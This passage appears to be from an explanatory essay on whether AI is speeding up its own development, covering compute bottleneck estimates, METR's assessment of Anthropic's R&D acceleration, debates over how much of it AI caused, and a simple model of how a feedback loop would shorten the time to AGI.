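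Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that labour could easily replace compute when they counted all research compute, so there was no ceiling. But there was a ceiling when they counted how many experiments at the scale of the leading models the compute would allow, because labour could not then replace compute. The sign of $\rho$ therefore depends on what kind of experiment a laboratory needs, which is what Davidson and his critics disagree about.

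He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. At fifteenfold growth per year, the same increase would take more than four years. He expects a shortage of compute to matter mostly late in the process, since values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first. But with a thousand times more labour, the pace at −0.2 is already a third of the pace at 0, and that difference could easily decide whether progress accelerates.

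### Anthropic's models are improving faster

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined the company's data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

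Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on which models and methods analysts use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

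According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data also include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. An earlier company estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, but they cover only a few months. They also help explain why the leading score on the public index has risen only slightly faster than usual.

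Anthropic had been more cautious, publicly describing the speed-up from AI in August as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a September document, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree less about the speed than about whether to call it a doubling. The distinction matters because Anthropic uses such thresholds to decide when AI research has become riskier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

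### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. For now, AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

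Employees describe a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model gave an average estimate that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this increase implies AI has more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as useful per line as the old. Others at METR disagree. AI may write longer programs, or programs nobody would have bothered to write before. Under Greenblatt's formula, even doubling researchers' output would speed up software progress by only about 46 percent, unless compute for experiments also grew.

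By a rough calculation, the reported doubling of the index's pace means that effective compute would have to grow 225-fold a year, up from fifteenfold in the earlier example. This assumes that the index rises in step with orders of magnitude of effective compute. If physical compute still grew fivefold a year, software would have to improve 45-fold, about three and a half times its earlier pace. By Greenblatt's formula, research labour would have to be nearly ten times as productive to achieve this without more compute for experiments. Employees report a similar gain, but METR has little confidence in those reports. It also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

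More compute for experiments could also explain the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories use separate compute to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy more research compute. Accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. Greenblatt's formula shows how that could happen. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

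One could still credit AI with the rest, since the company might not have bought the extra compute otherwise. But with a fixed supply of chips, the feedback loop would lose that part. If Tadepalli is right, the software feedback loop is weaker than a doubling suggests, and a chip shortage would weaken it further.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing the causes could show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

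A doubling also doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. If employees adopted a useful tool over a year, research could double in speed once and then stay there. If the pace instead goes on to reach three or four times its old level without faster growth in research compute, the loop is probably strong. METR saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about these limits several times and isn't confident.

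### What the loop does to the date

Suppose AI now makes progress twice as fast as before, and the pace doubles again with every four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If AGI was $x$ years away at the old rate, it will arrive in

$$\int_0^x\frac{ds}{2\times2^{s/4}}\approx2.9\left(1-2^{-x/4}\right)$$

years.

| Distance to AGI at the old pace | Pace stays at twice the old rate | Pace keeps rising |
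|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 8 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 12 years | 6 years | 2.5 years |

The loop makes AGI arrive sooner and shortens the last stretch of progress. In the rising case, the first four years' worth of progress takes 1.4 years and the next four take about nine months. A forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI would be 4 or 12 years away without the loop can narrow the date to a range of about a year, but only if they know how strong the loop is. For the middle distance, being wrong about whether the pace keeps rising shifts the forecast by almost two years, which is more than the difference between the shortest and longest distances in the last column.

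A strong loop could also offset a slowdown in chip production. If physical compute grew only 1.5-fold a year but algorithms improved twice as fast as before, or ninefold a year, effective compute would still grow 13.5-fold a year, almost as fast as in the example without a slowdown. But if improving algorithms takes ever more compute for experiments, the slowdown would also weaken the loop.

The start of the loop still depends on resources. No laboratory could have started it in 2015, because AI models first had to learn to program, which took large training runs and a huge amount of human code. Full automation may also require data that barely exist, such as records of how good researchers choose experiments, or it may require a way for models to learn from months of experience. If either requires a new idea, the start of the loop is as unpredictable as that idea. If the loop then runs quickly,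 most of the uncertainty about the date of AGI is about when the loop starts.

In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but they may be the ones for which AI has the least data or can't easily check its own work.

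### Fast progress and sudden arrival

The loop could bring AGI very quickly without any single jump in ability. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument relies only on ordinary software improvements that build on each other. Still, laboratories produce models in generations, each of which can take months to train. If progress ran at 30 times the old pace, a model trained over three months could be seven and a half years ahead of its predecessor on the old trend, close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. If the pace only doubled, as it is estimated to have done today, the same model would be six months ahead. Better algorithms could also shorten training, which would make each step smaller.

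The public may see AI improve in larger steps than its developers do. A company can use its best models to build better ones without releasing any of them, as Anthropic did with the models in METR's data. Its researchers could then see steady improvement over a year, while everyone else would see all of it on the day of release.
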